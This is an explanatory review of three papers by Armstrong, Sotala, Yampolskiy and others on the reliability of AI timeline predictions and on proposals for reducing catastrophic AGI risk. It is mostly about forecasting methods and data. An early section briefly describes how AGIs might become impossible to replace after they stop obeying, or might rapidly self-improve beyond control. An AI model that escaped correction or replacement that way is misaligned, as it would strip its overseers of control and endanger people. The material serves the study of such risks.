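# The first academic surveys of AI timeline predictions and of responses to AGI risk, 2012–2015

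## What were these surveys, and why were they written?

Between 2012 and 2014, a handful of researchers published three reviews of what other people had written about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Two assess whether the dates people had been predicting for human-level AI since the 1950s deserved any trust. The third collects proposals by scientists, philosophers and bloggers for keeping very capable machines from causing a disaster.

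The earliest of the three papers, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), is a conference paper that drew on a database of 257 published predictions, 95 of which gave a date for the arrival of human-level AI. It concluded that such dates are far more uncertain than they look. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarised that result and analysed five well-known claims about AI. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) sorted proposals for reducing the risk into measures for society, external constraints on AGI, and designs that would make AGI itself safe.

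Most of the authors worked at one of two institutes. Stuart Armstrong, who had trained in mathematics and computational biochemistry, was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Kaj Sotala, the only person to co-author all three papers, was a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and its reissue of the 2012 paper has the new name on the cover and the old one in the text. Roman Yampolskiy was a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, acknowledged in the 2012 paper for his advice, co-authored the 2014 one.

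### The terms

All three papers are about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy define it by contrast with "narrow" systems, which match people only in particular domains such as chess or arithmetic. An AGI would perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones that are new to it. They acknowledge that the sharp line between narrow and general is a simplification. The term "human-level AI" can suggest that the machine would think like a person, which "AGI" does not imply. Armstrong and Sotala mostly write just "AI", meaning a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a human's, and they mention "AGI" as the less ambiguous modern term.

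A timeline prediction gives a date by which such a machine will or will not exist. The mathematician Alan Turing made a famous early one in 1950, when he estimated that by 2000 a computer would have a 30% pass rate on his test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. During the talk *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong, 2012), an audience member asked Armstrong whether he had filtered the predictions by what each predictor meant by AGI. He replied that he had kept anything "in the vicinity of an AGI" because there were too few predictions to divide further. Some of the 95 dates therefore refer to machines a little below human level, and others to machines well above it.

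Sotala and Yampolskiy use a threshold from the literature on global disasters, which defines a catastrophic risk as one of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction. They mention mass unemployment and the power that AGI might give its owners, but set both aside to concentrate on machines that do harm even though their owners meant well. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when rapid automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in the stock market, as a present-day example, far below the catastrophic threshold, of software acting before a supervisor can react.

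They see two routes from there to a catastrophe. On the gradual route, AGIs do most jobs better than people, make more and more of the decisions, and become very hard to replace even if they stop being obedient. On the sudden route, AGIs quickly become far more numerous or more intelligent. That could happen because a conceptual breakthrough lets them run on much less hardware, or because they design ever faster hardware or become able to improve their own software. Neither route requires malice, since a powerful system that was merely indifferent to human survival could be enough.

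### What the authors wanted, and what they probably wanted

Armstrong and Sotala studied AI predictions because computer scientists, philosophers and journalists had declared AI impossible, just around the corner, or anything in between, all with much the same confidence. They asked whether these predictions contained anything useful or were just light entertainment. They hoped to build a "toolbox" that would help readers judge how reliable a given prediction is and help predictors make better ones, and they planned the 2012 paper as the first of a series.

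In the second paper, Armstrong and colleagues gave a more pointed reason for studying AI predictions. AI of this kind would transform society, they wrote, and many people had argued that it could be extremely dangerous, but those arguments are themselves predictions. The two prediction papers are therefore connected with the survey of responses, because anyone deciding whether AGI risk deserves attention relies on forecasts about AI and needs to know how good such forecasts tend to be. This question was slightly uncomfortable for the Singularity Institute to fund, since its own case for concern was also a forecast.

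The responses survey had a more practical aim. Sotala and Yampolskiy wanted to provide "a map of the field to newcomers and veterans alike", and MIRI recommended it both as a guide for researchers and as an introduction for people new to the subject. An early version included a franker explanation. Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser (2012), in *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, reported that they had never met anyone familiar with all of the proposals and had not known them all themselves. They also warned that their comments came from "an SI-ish point of view", meaning that of the Singularity Institute.

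The institute probably also wanted something academics could cite. This is an inference, since MIRI's announcements mention guiding researchers and introducing newcomers but not citation. But the survey's reference list makes it fairly clear that academics who wanted to discuss the arguments it reviews, even to reject them, had little to cite. The corrected version has eight entries for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute and one of the main sources of those arguments. Three are posts on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, three are files on the institute's website, and one is an essay on his own site. Only the eighth, a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume, is listed with an academic publisher. The 2012 paper had the same problem on a smaller scale, since Armstrong and Sotala had to send readers to a LessWrong post for the full working of one of its methods.

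The publication history of *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* also suggests that it was meant to be citable. The authors took down the public draft to avoid annoying future publishers, and tried to place the survey in an academic book. But when it proved too long for a journal, MIRI published it whole in 2013 instead of cutting it. A reader on the paper's LessWrong discussion page asked whether MIRI had considered deliberately writing shorter versions of its papers for journals, since they were "consistently too long". A shorter version would have been the obvious choice if being citable had been the overriding aim, so completeness seems to have mattered at least as much.

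### The prediction papers: a database, a talk and two publications

To make the database, which came first, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for predictions from 1950 onwards, and Sotala analysed and categorised what they found. In the LessWrong post that released the files, *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong thanked the Singularity Institute and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, "who commissioned and paid for it". The sponsor had a stake in the subject, which is a reason for some care, and Armstrong responded by putting everything online. He released one version of the file with his "median estimates", the single year to which he had reduced each prediction, and another without them, so that readers could make their own estimates before seeing his. He asked anyone who tried this to settle on their criteria in advance.

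This kind of checking changed the work. Armstrong's first public analysis, the LessWrong post *AI timeline predictions*, touched on the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict AI will arrive just before they expect to die. He thought the claim looked wrong but could not test it properly because, as far as he knew, the database did not include the predictors' ages. A commenter pointed out that the ages were in a file he had not been looking at. Armstrong then updated the post and credited Sotala with the more rigorous evidence, and the published paper included a test of the law. The checking missed a more serious mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding that experts and non-experts predict alike to an error in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed with her.

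Armstrong also presented the results at the 2012 Singularity Summit, a conference of the Singularity Institute. He said that reducing each prediction to one year was "a somewhat subjective process" and encouraged the audience to look at the data and perhaps give their own estimates. He mainly asked people to widen their uncertainty in both directions. His own 80% range for the arrival of AGI, which he described as not fully formalised, was 5 to 100 years. One questioner asked whether he had compared AI predictions with predictions about similar problems that people eventually solved. Armstrong said this was a very good idea but that he had not done it, mainly because he had no convenient database for other fields.

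The paper comes from the Beyond AI conference, held in Pilsen in the Czech Republic on 5 and 6 November 2012. The University of West Bohemia published the proceedings, and Springer reprinted the paper in 2015. In the LessWrong thread *How We’re Predicting AI*, a reader complained that the dates on the first edition's graphs were illegible. Jan Romportl, one of the editors of the proceedings, apologised, explained that the printer's software had compressed the images while cropping the pages, and replaced the electronic version. The same reader found the criticism of experts weak and suggested that experts might be forming a consensus that non-experts followed. Armstrong replied that predictors very rarely cited one another and that he had seen no sign of a consensus.

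The second paper was written in the months after the Pilsen conference, although it was not published until 2014. The *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* received the manuscript from Armstrong and colleagues on 28 March 2013, accepted it on 25 April, and put it online on 25 April 2014. Readers of LessWrong had already seen much of it, since Armstrong, in *[LINK] The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, described it as similar to a series of posts he had written there. Nine volunteers assessed the forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil for one of the case studies. When the article came out, MIRI's *New Paper* credited Sotala's share to "his time as a MIRI researcher", which had ended by then.

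### The responses survey: from LessWrong to a physics journal

The survey of responses took longer to publish. Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser posted a draft on LessWrong in November 2012 and took comments for a week, until the 23rd. They intended it for the sequel to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of academic essays that Springer had published that year. The next version was a MIRI technical report, published in July 2013. Muehlhauser was no longer an author, though Sotala and Yampolskiy thank him in the later journal version for "extensive assistance throughout the writing process". In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala called the report the first comprehensive survey of the field and the paper he was proudest of, and said he had done the vast majority of the work. He gave its length as 82 pages, with over 250 references.

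An event organised by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström led to the survey's formal publication in *Physica Scripta*, a journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences that mostly covers physics. The journal received the manuscript on 15 April 2014, accepted it on 13 November and published it online on 19 December as an "invited comment" in its 2015 volume, so citations give either year. The acknowledgements list about fifty people by name, along with two anonymous reviewers and "several users" of LessWrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a major book on the subject, appeared in 2014, after Sotala and Yampolskiy had written their text, and they explained in a footnote that they had no time to take proper account of it. The survey therefore largely describes the field as it stood before that book, even when it is cited as a 2015 paper.

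In May 2015, *Corrigendum* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) replaced 33 entries in the reference list, all works by Ben Goertzel, Robin Hanson, Bill Hibbard or Yudkowsky. The text did not change, but the correction matters to anyone who follows up a citation. For instance, in the original list number 105 was a 2006 paper by Goertzel on the limits of "AI friendliness", and in the corrected list it is his 2002 essay on AI morality.

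## How did the authors sort and test AI predictions?

The two prediction papers define predictions broadly. In the 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala count anything that constrains what one expects of the future, including dates, conditional claims such as "if A, then B will happen", and claims that something is impossible. The conservation of energy, for instance, rules out every possible perpetual motion machine. In the later paper, Armstrong and colleagues connect this definition to the philosopher Karl Popper's notion of falsifiability, and treat every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. Their definition includes a good deal of philosophy that wasn't written as forecasting.

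### Four types and six methods

The authors sort predictions by what the predictor claims and by how the predictor arrived at it. They distinguish four types of claim, and the examples here are their own.

| Type | Form of the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | A milestone will arrive by a given date | Within a decade, AIs will be replacing scientists |
| Scenarios | If certain conditions hold, an outcome will follow | Human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy will cause mass unemployment |
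| Plans | If someone carries out this plan, it will work | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce an AI |
| Issues and metastatements | Some or all approaches face a problem, or the whole field has some property | Nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology |

A causal model, one of the six methods, starts from facts about a situation and works out what they will cause, as a physicist does with momentum and charge. Outside the hard sciences, people rarely understand the causes well enough to build such a model. One example from AI is a law that Ray Kurzweil proposed. It is supposed to explain the pace of both evolution and technology, and it yields a date for an explosion of growth.

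A non-causal model only extends a trend. The standard example is Moore's law, which goes back to a 1965 paper by Gordon Moore and holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The outside view groups several cases, claims that they all follow the same trend, and applies that trend to a new member of the group. Someone might notice that hard disks, network capacity and pixels per dollar have all grown much as transistor counts have, add AI to the group, and conclude that AI will improve exponentially too. Predictors rarely justify the grouping, which is the weak step in the argument.

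Philosophical arguments include the philosopher John Lucas's 1961 argument that AI is impossible. Expert judgement fills gaps in an argument. For example, an expert may use Moore's law to work out when computers will reach a certain power and predict AI for that year, but readers have to trust the expert that this much power is enough. Non-expert judgement comes from journalists, chief executives and specialists speaking outside their field. Armstrong and colleagues put part of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI research in this category because he had no background in AI.

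The scheme is loose, and Armstrong and Sotala invite readers to adapt or discard it. The 2014 paper assigns at least two methods to each of its five case studies, and four to Kurzweil's book. Readers therefore can't use a label to decide how far to trust a whole prediction, though it can help them see which step rests on a model and which on someone's assertion. The authors ultimately wanted to find out how reliable the different methods are. They only partly succeeded, because apart from comparing experts with non-experts, they did not measure how well each method had done.

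### Turning an argument into a testable claim

Some claims take more work than others to turn into testable predictions. Kurzweil's claim that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 was already testable. Another author's prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040 requires a close reading of the paper to work out what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what would not. The hardest cases are philosophical arguments with no obvious observable consequences. For these, the authors look for the intuition behind the argument and ask what a person who shared it would expect to happen.

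Lucas's argument, for example, relies on a result by the logician Kurt Gödel. In any formal system that contains arithmetic, one can build a "Gödel sentence" that amounts to "there is no proof of this sentence". A consistent system cannot prove its Gödel sentence, so the sentence is true. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could never recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, while people supposedly can recognise the truth of theirs.

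Armstrong and colleagues point out that it is unclear how anyone could test this conclusion, because it sets no limit on what an intelligent machine could do. They attribute the argument's persuasiveness to the sense that Gödel-like sentences cause real trouble for anyone who tries to build an AI. They keep only that part, which they state as "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs". The 2012 version adds that programmers will have to deal with the problem somehow.

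Armstrong and Sotala treat two other philosophical works in the same way. Thomas Nagel argued that people can never understand what it is like to be a bat. The authors turn this into a forecast that if someone made a bat intelligent enough to share a language with us, each side would at some point fail to convey what its experiences feel like. Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform the others in every circumstance. His result still allows for a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it yields almost no prediction, even though it sounds like a proof against AI.

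They concede that a predictor may reject the extracted version, but they don't think this matters much, because the intuitive reasons for believing the argument are also reasons for believing the prediction. This seems a fine way to find useful warnings in philosophy, but it is a poor way to test Lucas's argument. If programmers ran into trouble with self-reference, solved it, and built a human-level AI, the extracted prediction would have come true even though Lucas was wrong. The prediction could also hardly fail, since it has no date and no measure of how much trouble counts as a problem. It is doubtful whether it meets the authors' own standard of falsifiability.

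The authors warn that someone extracting a prediction can easily distort it in the ways Schopenhauer recommends at the start of *The Art of Always Being Right*, by stretching an opponent's claims or narrowing one's own. Their only safeguard is to ask people to look for the most reasonable testable version first and decide later whether it is true.

### Finding the hidden assumption

Another tool is to examine a prediction's premises instead of its conclusion. Experts often disagree without addressing each other's arguments, and readers then pick the view they like or the expert they admire. Identifying the unstated premise that divides the experts narrows the dispute and makes it clearer whose expertise is relevant. The authors allow the analyst to supply premises that the predictor never consciously held.

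They return to Lucas and compare his machine with his human. The machine is a formal system, so it must be either incomplete (unable to see that its Gödel sentence is true) or inconsistent (able to prove false statements). The human is supposed to escape this by reasoning about the system from outside. But nobody has written down a human Gödel sentence, so nobody knows whether people would recognise it as true. People are also inconsistent, yet their reasoning does not completely collapse. Neither people nor real computers are "logically omniscient", because they cannot prove all of the infinitely many things there are to prove. Lucas therefore needs the further premise that a real program on a real machine behaves more like a logically omniscient formal system than like a person.

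Armstrong and Sotala call this premise one of the real sources of disagreement, without saying that it is false. A defender of Lucas might dispute even that, because limits on time and memory only shorten the list of sentences that a consistent program can prove, so they bring it no closer to proving its Gödel sentence. Armstrong and Sotala's rule is to keep clarifying a prediction until all or most parties could agree on where the disagreement lies, but to stop before it turns into a hundred pages of special cases. They do not report asking anyone on Lucas's side whether they had located the disagreement correctly.

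### The counterfactual resiliency check

Non-causal models are harder to examine, because a forecaster can extend a trend without explaining why it should continue. Analysts usually vary a model's parameters to see whether its prediction breaks down, but this tests the model's robustness rather than its accuracy. Armstrong and Sotala write that without an external test, critics can only say whether a model feels right or wrong to them. They propose a "counterfactual resiliency check", which Armstrong works through at length on LessWrong in *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* (2012).

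A model of this kind takes some past trends and derives a prediction from them, and in due course there is a real outcome. The checker imagines that history had gone differently and attempts two things:

- to change the trends, and with them the prediction, while leaving the outcome alone;
- to change the outcome while leaving the trends, and with them the prediction, alone.

If either is possible, Armstrong takes that as a strong sign that the model doesn't work. The checker may change anything the model ignores, but the imagined world must fit the best available knowledge of how the real one works.

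Armstrong first tries this on an invented claim that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther's 95 theses of 1517, whatever happened outside Europe. If huge asteroids had landed in the English Channel, the outcome would have changed but the prediction would not. If Luther had appeared in 1217 and been ignored, the prediction would have moved three centuries earlier, with little effect on the outcome. An imaginary defender replies that he obviously meant "barring asteroids", and that Luther needed printing presses and a literate public. Armstrong considers this progress because the defender has now said what his model depends on.

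### Hanson's revolutions and Moore's law

The real target was a model by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that he expected a break in economic history more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that machine intelligence could cause it. Econlib (2008) quoted his central inference that if a new transition followed the pattern of the past two, the world economy would soon go from doubling in about 15 years to doubling in a week to a month.

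In Armstrong's summary, Hanson's model is based on the gaps between four revolutions (brains, hunting, agriculture and industry) and the growth rates that followed them. It predicts another revolution about three centuries after the industrial one, caused by AI or brain emulations, which are working copies of human brains on computers.

Armstrong argued that the dates and growth rates behind Hanson's prediction could easily have been different. A harsher climate or a different arrangement of continents could have confined people to hunting almost indefinitely. Very nutritious crops and hundreds of domesticable species, instead of the 30 to 40 that existed, could have brought agriculture forward. The ancient Greeks had steam engines and mathematicians, and might have started an industrial revolution. Europe might have had its revolution later without large coal reserves. Growth rates could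 also have varied with the supply of prey, the frequency of crop blight, or whether Charles Babbage finished his calculating machines for the British government. With different dates and rates, Hanson would have predicted a different date for brain emulations.

Armstrong could also imagine a different outcome with the same economic history. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easy to preserve and slice, and adequate emulations might have existed by the 1960s or 1970s. If human brains had been more delicate, emulation might have been far harder than it is. Hanson's inputs, and therefore his prediction, would be the same in each case, so his model fails in both directions.

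Moore's law held up much better. Armstrong imagined that some transistor designs had not been available, that silicon was scarce, that Intel had gone bust early, or that nobody had discovered photolithography, the technique for printing circuits onto chips. None of these changes would clearly have stopped the trend, which had already survived moves to very different technologies. The check did identify two conditions for the trend, a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. For the first, Armstrong and colleagues cite a claim that Soviet computers did not follow Moore's law, though they are more confident that Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones.

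Armstrong explains why Moore's law passes partly by appealing to ignorance. He writes that some trivial change might have derailed it, but nobody knows which, so nobody can use their knowledge of the rest of the world to argue against it. LessWrong's wiki entry on the check, *Counterfactual resiliency*, gives a better reason: so many factors contribute to the doubling that changing any one of them would have a limited effect. Only the second reason is evidence for the law. If ignorance of the causes were enough to pass, the trends people understand least would pass most easily.

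It is also unclear what failing the check means. In the papers, its purpose is to find "the nodes of disagreement", not to rule models out. Armstrong and Sotala imagine someone who believes that Protestantism was both a fluke and essential to the industrial revolution. In their view, this person should not simply declare Hanson wrong, but should conclude that his model has an extra hidden assumption, that Protestantism was either inevitable or inessential. Sometimes the conclusions are stronger. In the LessWrong post, Armstrong says that Hanson's model "fails", and the 2014 paper uses the same check to judge one of Kurzweil's laws almost certainly in error.

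Hanson was also more tentative than the summary suggests. In the mailing-list message *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he made the forecast depend on new modes of growth being comparable to the old ones. He called it "a fantastic and radical prediction" that was "perhaps worthy of further study". He could accept all of Armstrong's alternative histories and still hold that the pattern in our actual history is worth examining.

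### How much depends on the checker?

Armstrong expected readers to think he was being unfair to Hanson, since he had imagined rearranging the continents to make his point. He replied in the post that Hanson claims predictive power for the growth rates alone, not for growth rates combined with a detailed history of accidents. He argued that something is wrong with the model if plate tectonics affects how long after the industrial revolution emulations arrive.

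If industry had begun in ancient Greece, the gap between agriculture and industry would be about 10,000 years instead of 12,000. In the most damaging objection, a commenter guessed that this would move Hanson's estimate by perhaps a decade, well within its margin of error. Armstrong had shown that the inputs could change, but not that the prediction would change much relative to the industrial revolution. The Greek example also breaks his procedure's requirement that the outcome stay fixed, because an earlier industrial revolution would presumably have led to earlier computers and emulations. The hibernating ancestors are a better case against Hanson, because there the outcome changes while the trends stay the same.

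The same commenter disputed the history, arguing that if steam engines, philosophers and mathematicians were the critical ingredients, the industrial revolution would have happened in Greece. He instead credited centuries of relative peace, demographic change, cheap coal and the joint-stock company, and these causes would make it much harder to move the event by two millennia. Another reader pointed out that people developed agriculture independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, after a couple of million years without it. That looks less like an accident than Armstrong's scenarios imply. Someone suggested the end of the last ice age as a common cause, but this partly supports Armstrong, since a different climate would then have meant a different date. Participants disagreed on whether the near-simultaneous start of agriculture supported Hanson's model or counted against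 it.

Another objection was that the check may only measure sample size. Moore's law has about 25 doublings behind it, while Hanson's pattern has four cases and the Luther claim has one, so Moore's law would be expected to look sturdier. Someone replied in the thread that Hanson's data include Moore's law and so have at least as many trials. This reply fails because, as another commenter explained, Hanson's claim is about a pattern across whole eras of growth, and each era or transition is a single trial. The sample-size objection seems right but limited, since counting cases would not have revealed the dependence on a market economy.

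Other readers asked who decides which alternative histories are plausible, and complained that Armstrong had tested Moore's law too leniently, since an asteroid in 1985 would have stopped it. He had assumed "no disaster" for Hanson's model as well. But the 2014 paper tests Moore's law on the assumption that technological civilisation endures, while it tests Hanson's model against changes in how that civilisation arose.

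Tetlock and Lebow (2001) had already studied this kind of reasoning among professional observers of world politics in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*. Experts who were strongly committed to a general law of history, and who liked settled explanations, were more likely to reject scenarios in which events could easily have gone another way. Encouraging experts to explore such scenarios surprised many of them, but the more effort they put in, the greater the risk that they would assign too much probability to too many alternatives.

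Both findings are a problem for the check. A believer in Hanson's pattern would probably dismiss the Greek steam age without considering it, while someone who had spent time inventing alternatives, as Armstrong more or less had, would tend to find them too plausible. Armstrong wrote that he had never seen the approach used before. Tetlock and Lebow's experts were doing something very similar, although the study was about how people reason and did not propose a test for forecasts.

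Armstrong called the check "very informal and subjective for the moment" and hoped to formalise it with readers' help. The 2012 paper describes the method as new and certain to be refined, and the 2014 paper repeats that sentence almost word for word.

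## What did the database of 95 dated predictions appear to show?

The counterfactual check deals with one model at a time, and many people who predict AI offer no model to check. Armstrong and Sotala could test dated predictions more simply, by gathering as many as possible and comparing the dates for agreement or suspicious patterns.

### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala call Wang and Potter's search for predictions systematic, and in the 2014 paper Armstrong and colleagues call it an exhaustive search of the online literature. Neither paper describes the search in more detail, and Armstrong conceded in *AI timeline predictions* that the list was "necessarily incomplete". The total of 257 reflects the authors' broad definition of a prediction, which includes even the argument that computers can't think because they don't have bodies.

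Armstrong kept 95 of these predictions because he could construe them as giving a date for human-level AI. He stressed the word "construed" because very few predictors had named a year and given it a 50% chance. Some had given a range of years, and some entries were surveys of several experts.

The 95 dates leave out the strongest sceptics, because someone who thinks AI is impossible doesn't give a date for it. Armstrong noticed that this distorts comparisons over time. In the early days of computing, people were willing to call AI impossible, so they are missing from the graphs. Later sceptics were more likely to say "in a century or two", so they appear in the data.

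The sample probably also over-represents people who expect AI soon. One commenter on the post pointed out that people who believe AI timelines are short are more likely to think them worth discussing in public, and suggested separating volunteered predictions from survey answers. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that experts who publish predictions may differ from the mainstream in their fields, though they had only one data point to support this.

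The 95 predictions came from fewer than 95 people. Sotala could compare the predicted date with the predictor's lifespan for 65 of the predictions, and those came from only 46 people. According to *AI timeline prediction data*, the database includes Armstrong's own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he classed as non-expert and no longer stood by.

### Reducing each prediction to one year

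To choose the "median estimate" for each prediction, Armstrong followed these rules:

- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% likelihood, he took that year.
- If the entry was a collection of expert opinions, he took the date of the median expert.
- If the predictor mentioned only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he took that date without adjusting it.

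He justified the last rule by saying that the list contained roughly as many machines below human level as above it, and not many of either. Under these rules, every estimate is either a date the predictor gave or the midpoint of a range.

A prediction that AI will arrive "between 2020 and 2045" would have a midpoint of 2032.5, so its median estimate would be 2032. If someone said in 2000 that AI would arrive "within thirty years", the estimate would be 2030 if the phrase named an end date, or 2015 if it described a range from 2000 to 2030. Armstrong read extracts from the original texts to decide such cases, and he described his choices as somewhat arbitrary.

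The choice moves this estimate by fifteen years. AI Impacts, the research project for which Grace wrote her correction of the 2012 paper, gave a more extreme example in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" and someone who expects it "within about 100 years" probably don't mean to disagree by fifty years, but the midpoint rule can put them that far apart. The rule can also move long deadlines into the near future, because "within forty years", read as a range, becomes twenty years away.

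The rule for surveys also discards information. It gives a survey of many researchers the same weight as a single journalist's guess, although surveys are the best source of opinions from people who did not volunteer them. A commenter suggested splitting the surveys into individual answers where the records allowed it. Armstrong agreed that this was possible and called the whole analysis "very open to improvements".

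### How far apart were the dates?

The median estimates varied widely. Seven fell after 2100, and gaps of fifty years were common among the rest, which had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 26 years. AI Impacts later calculated that half of all the estimates were for 2030 or earlier, and that the mean was 2040 because a few very distant dates raised it.

Armstrong and Sotala took this spread as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well. If people with similar training give dates half a century apart, most of them must be badly wrong, and an outsider can't easily tell which ones aren't. Armstrong and colleagues also saw no sign that the dates were converging, and wrote that the predictions seemed "little better than random guesses".

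The standard deviation exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because people made these predictions over six decades. If one person in 1960 and another in 2010 had both said "in twenty years", their dates would be 1980 and 2030, fifty years apart even though both expected the same wait. The length of the wait each person predicted is more informative. These waits also varied a lot, and twelve were longer than 75 years.

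One reader redrew Armstrong's graph and thought it showed four or five schools of thought. The earliest school expected robots by about 2000, a large group favoured the 2020s and 2030s, and four predictors had apparently settled on 2200 because it was a round number. Another reader replied that with so few data points, anyone repeating the exercise would probably find different clusters. That seems right, and it is a reason to be cautious about the patterns reported in the paper too.

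### Is AI always about twenty years away?

According to an old joke, AI is always the same distance in the future. Armstrong and Sotala explain why this might be true. People who predict AI in about twenty years can claim that their work will soon be relevant, without being proved wrong during their current careers.

For each prediction, the authors subtracted the year it was made from its median estimate. They then counted how many predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead, and compared experts (people with experience in fields such as AI research or software development) with journalists, writers and amateurs. The expert comparison is no longer valid because of the spreadsheet error that Grace found, so the first two rows below only record what the authors published.

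| Group, as published | Predictions | 16–25 years ahead | Standard deviation of dates up to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Experts" | 62 | 21 (34%) | 26 years |
| "Non-experts" | 33 | 13 (39%) | 27 years |
| All | 95 | 34 (36%) | 26 years |

The paper calls the experts' 34% "weak evidence" that they prefer this range. Its conclusion is worded more strongly, citing evidence that experts were "systematically preferring" it. The weaker wording fits the data better, because any set of predictions will be denser in some ranges than in others, and almost two thirds of the experts' predictions fell outside this one.

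The 15-to-25-year range also seems to have come from the data. In his August 2012 post, Armstrong tested the stereotype that new technology is always 20 to 30 years away. He found that it was "not exactly born out", but that a range of 15 to 25 years would be. By November, the paper was presenting 15 to 25 years as the folk belief under test and reporting that the evidence supported it. A range chosen to fit a set of predictions will do well when tested on those same predictions. The predictions do cluster, but it would take new data to confirm that this range stands out.

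Armstrong and Sotala found the similarity between the groups more disturbing than the peak. They inferred that experts and non-experts might be using similar psychological procedures to produce their dates, though they acknowledged that experts could still be more accurate. Thirteen non-experts chose the range, and about 11 would have if they had chosen it as often as the experts did. A commenter was over 95% confident that a formal statistical test would find no difference between the groups. Armstrong agreed, and said he had not run one because with so little data it would give only "a spurious feeling of certainty".

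The non-experts might also have been copying the experts. Armstrong thought this unlikely, because people who copied a date would match the experts' dates but not the number of years between prediction and arrival. That is true of someone who repeats an old date, but a journalist who repeats what a researcher said last year would be predicting almost as far ahead as the researcher did. When the paper came out, a participant in the LessWrong thread remembered many non-experts basing their predictions on what experts had said. Armstrong remembered otherwise, but wrote that the participant had probably seen more of the data.

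### The predictions that had already failed

By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions had passed without human-level AI. Most were made before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, a period of disappointment and reduced interest in AI. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how far ahead the 15 predictors had been looking, and saw an "uncanny similarity" to the graphs for experts and non-experts. They concluded that recent predictions probably suffered from the same biases and errors as the old ones.

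In the August post, Armstrong accepted that modern experts might be right this time, because they might have better information or AI might be imminent. But he thought it extraordinarily unlikely that unbiased, well-informed people would produce the same distribution of predicted waiting times as their biased, ill-informed predecessors.

This suspicion is reasonable, but 15 predictions are too few to confirm it. They are also unusual, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if it was made long ago or expected AI soon. A prediction made in 2000 that AI was twenty years away, for example, could not yet have failed. Armstrong noticed that the failed group contained no very distant dates, and explained that before the 1990s nobody in the database had looked more than fifty years ahead. This was partly a result of how he had prepared the data. Another commenter recalled a survey from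 the 1970s or 1980s in which some experts had given longer timelines, which would have disappeared when Armstrong reduced the survey to its median.

People were already predicting AI in twenty years when there had been much less progress, so a forecast like this need not be a response to the latest progress, even if it sounds like one. In his Singularity Summit talk, Armstrong asked the audience to guess who had predicted AI in 15 to 25 years. He then told them that various people had done so in 2010, in 2011, and that year, as well as on other dates going back much more than 25 years.

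### Do people expect AI just before they die?

The Maes-Garreau law instead attributes bad predictions to people's hope that AI will save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed the law in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point* and named it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and the journalist Joel Garreau. In a 1993 talk, Maes compared the dates by which people expected to be able to download their minds into computers with the years they would turn seventy. Maes did not keep the data, but according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Kelly quotes, the years matched for each person.

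Kelly's article contains two versions of the idea. Maes had noticed that predicted dates clustered just before the predictors' expected deaths. Kelly's formal law is only that most favourable predictions about future technology are for dates within the predictor's lifetime. A 30-year-old who expects AI in twenty years fits Kelly's law but not Maes's pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala tested for the pattern that Maes had described. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) placed the arrival of AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, before or after. They concluded that the pattern did not hold in their data.

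The paper doesn't give the number of predictions that would fall near zero by chance, so 22% is hard to interpret. A commenter on the August post had raised this problem and suggested estimating the number by pairing ages with predictions at random. As a rough guide, if the 55 predictions had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of the predictors' deaths, about ten would have been within five years of zero. Twelve is slightly more than that, but far short of the match that Maes reported.

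Sotala's earlier analysis, posted under *AI timeline predictions*, is more informative because he listed his results. He started with 65 predictions for which either the predictor's age was on record or the predicted date was so late that the predictor would obviously be dead by then. Assuming that everyone would live to 80, he found that 31 predictions placed AI's arrival within the predictor's lifetime and 34 placed it afterwards. He then kept only each person's earliest prediction, which left 19 within the predictor's lifetime and 27 after it, or 46 in total.

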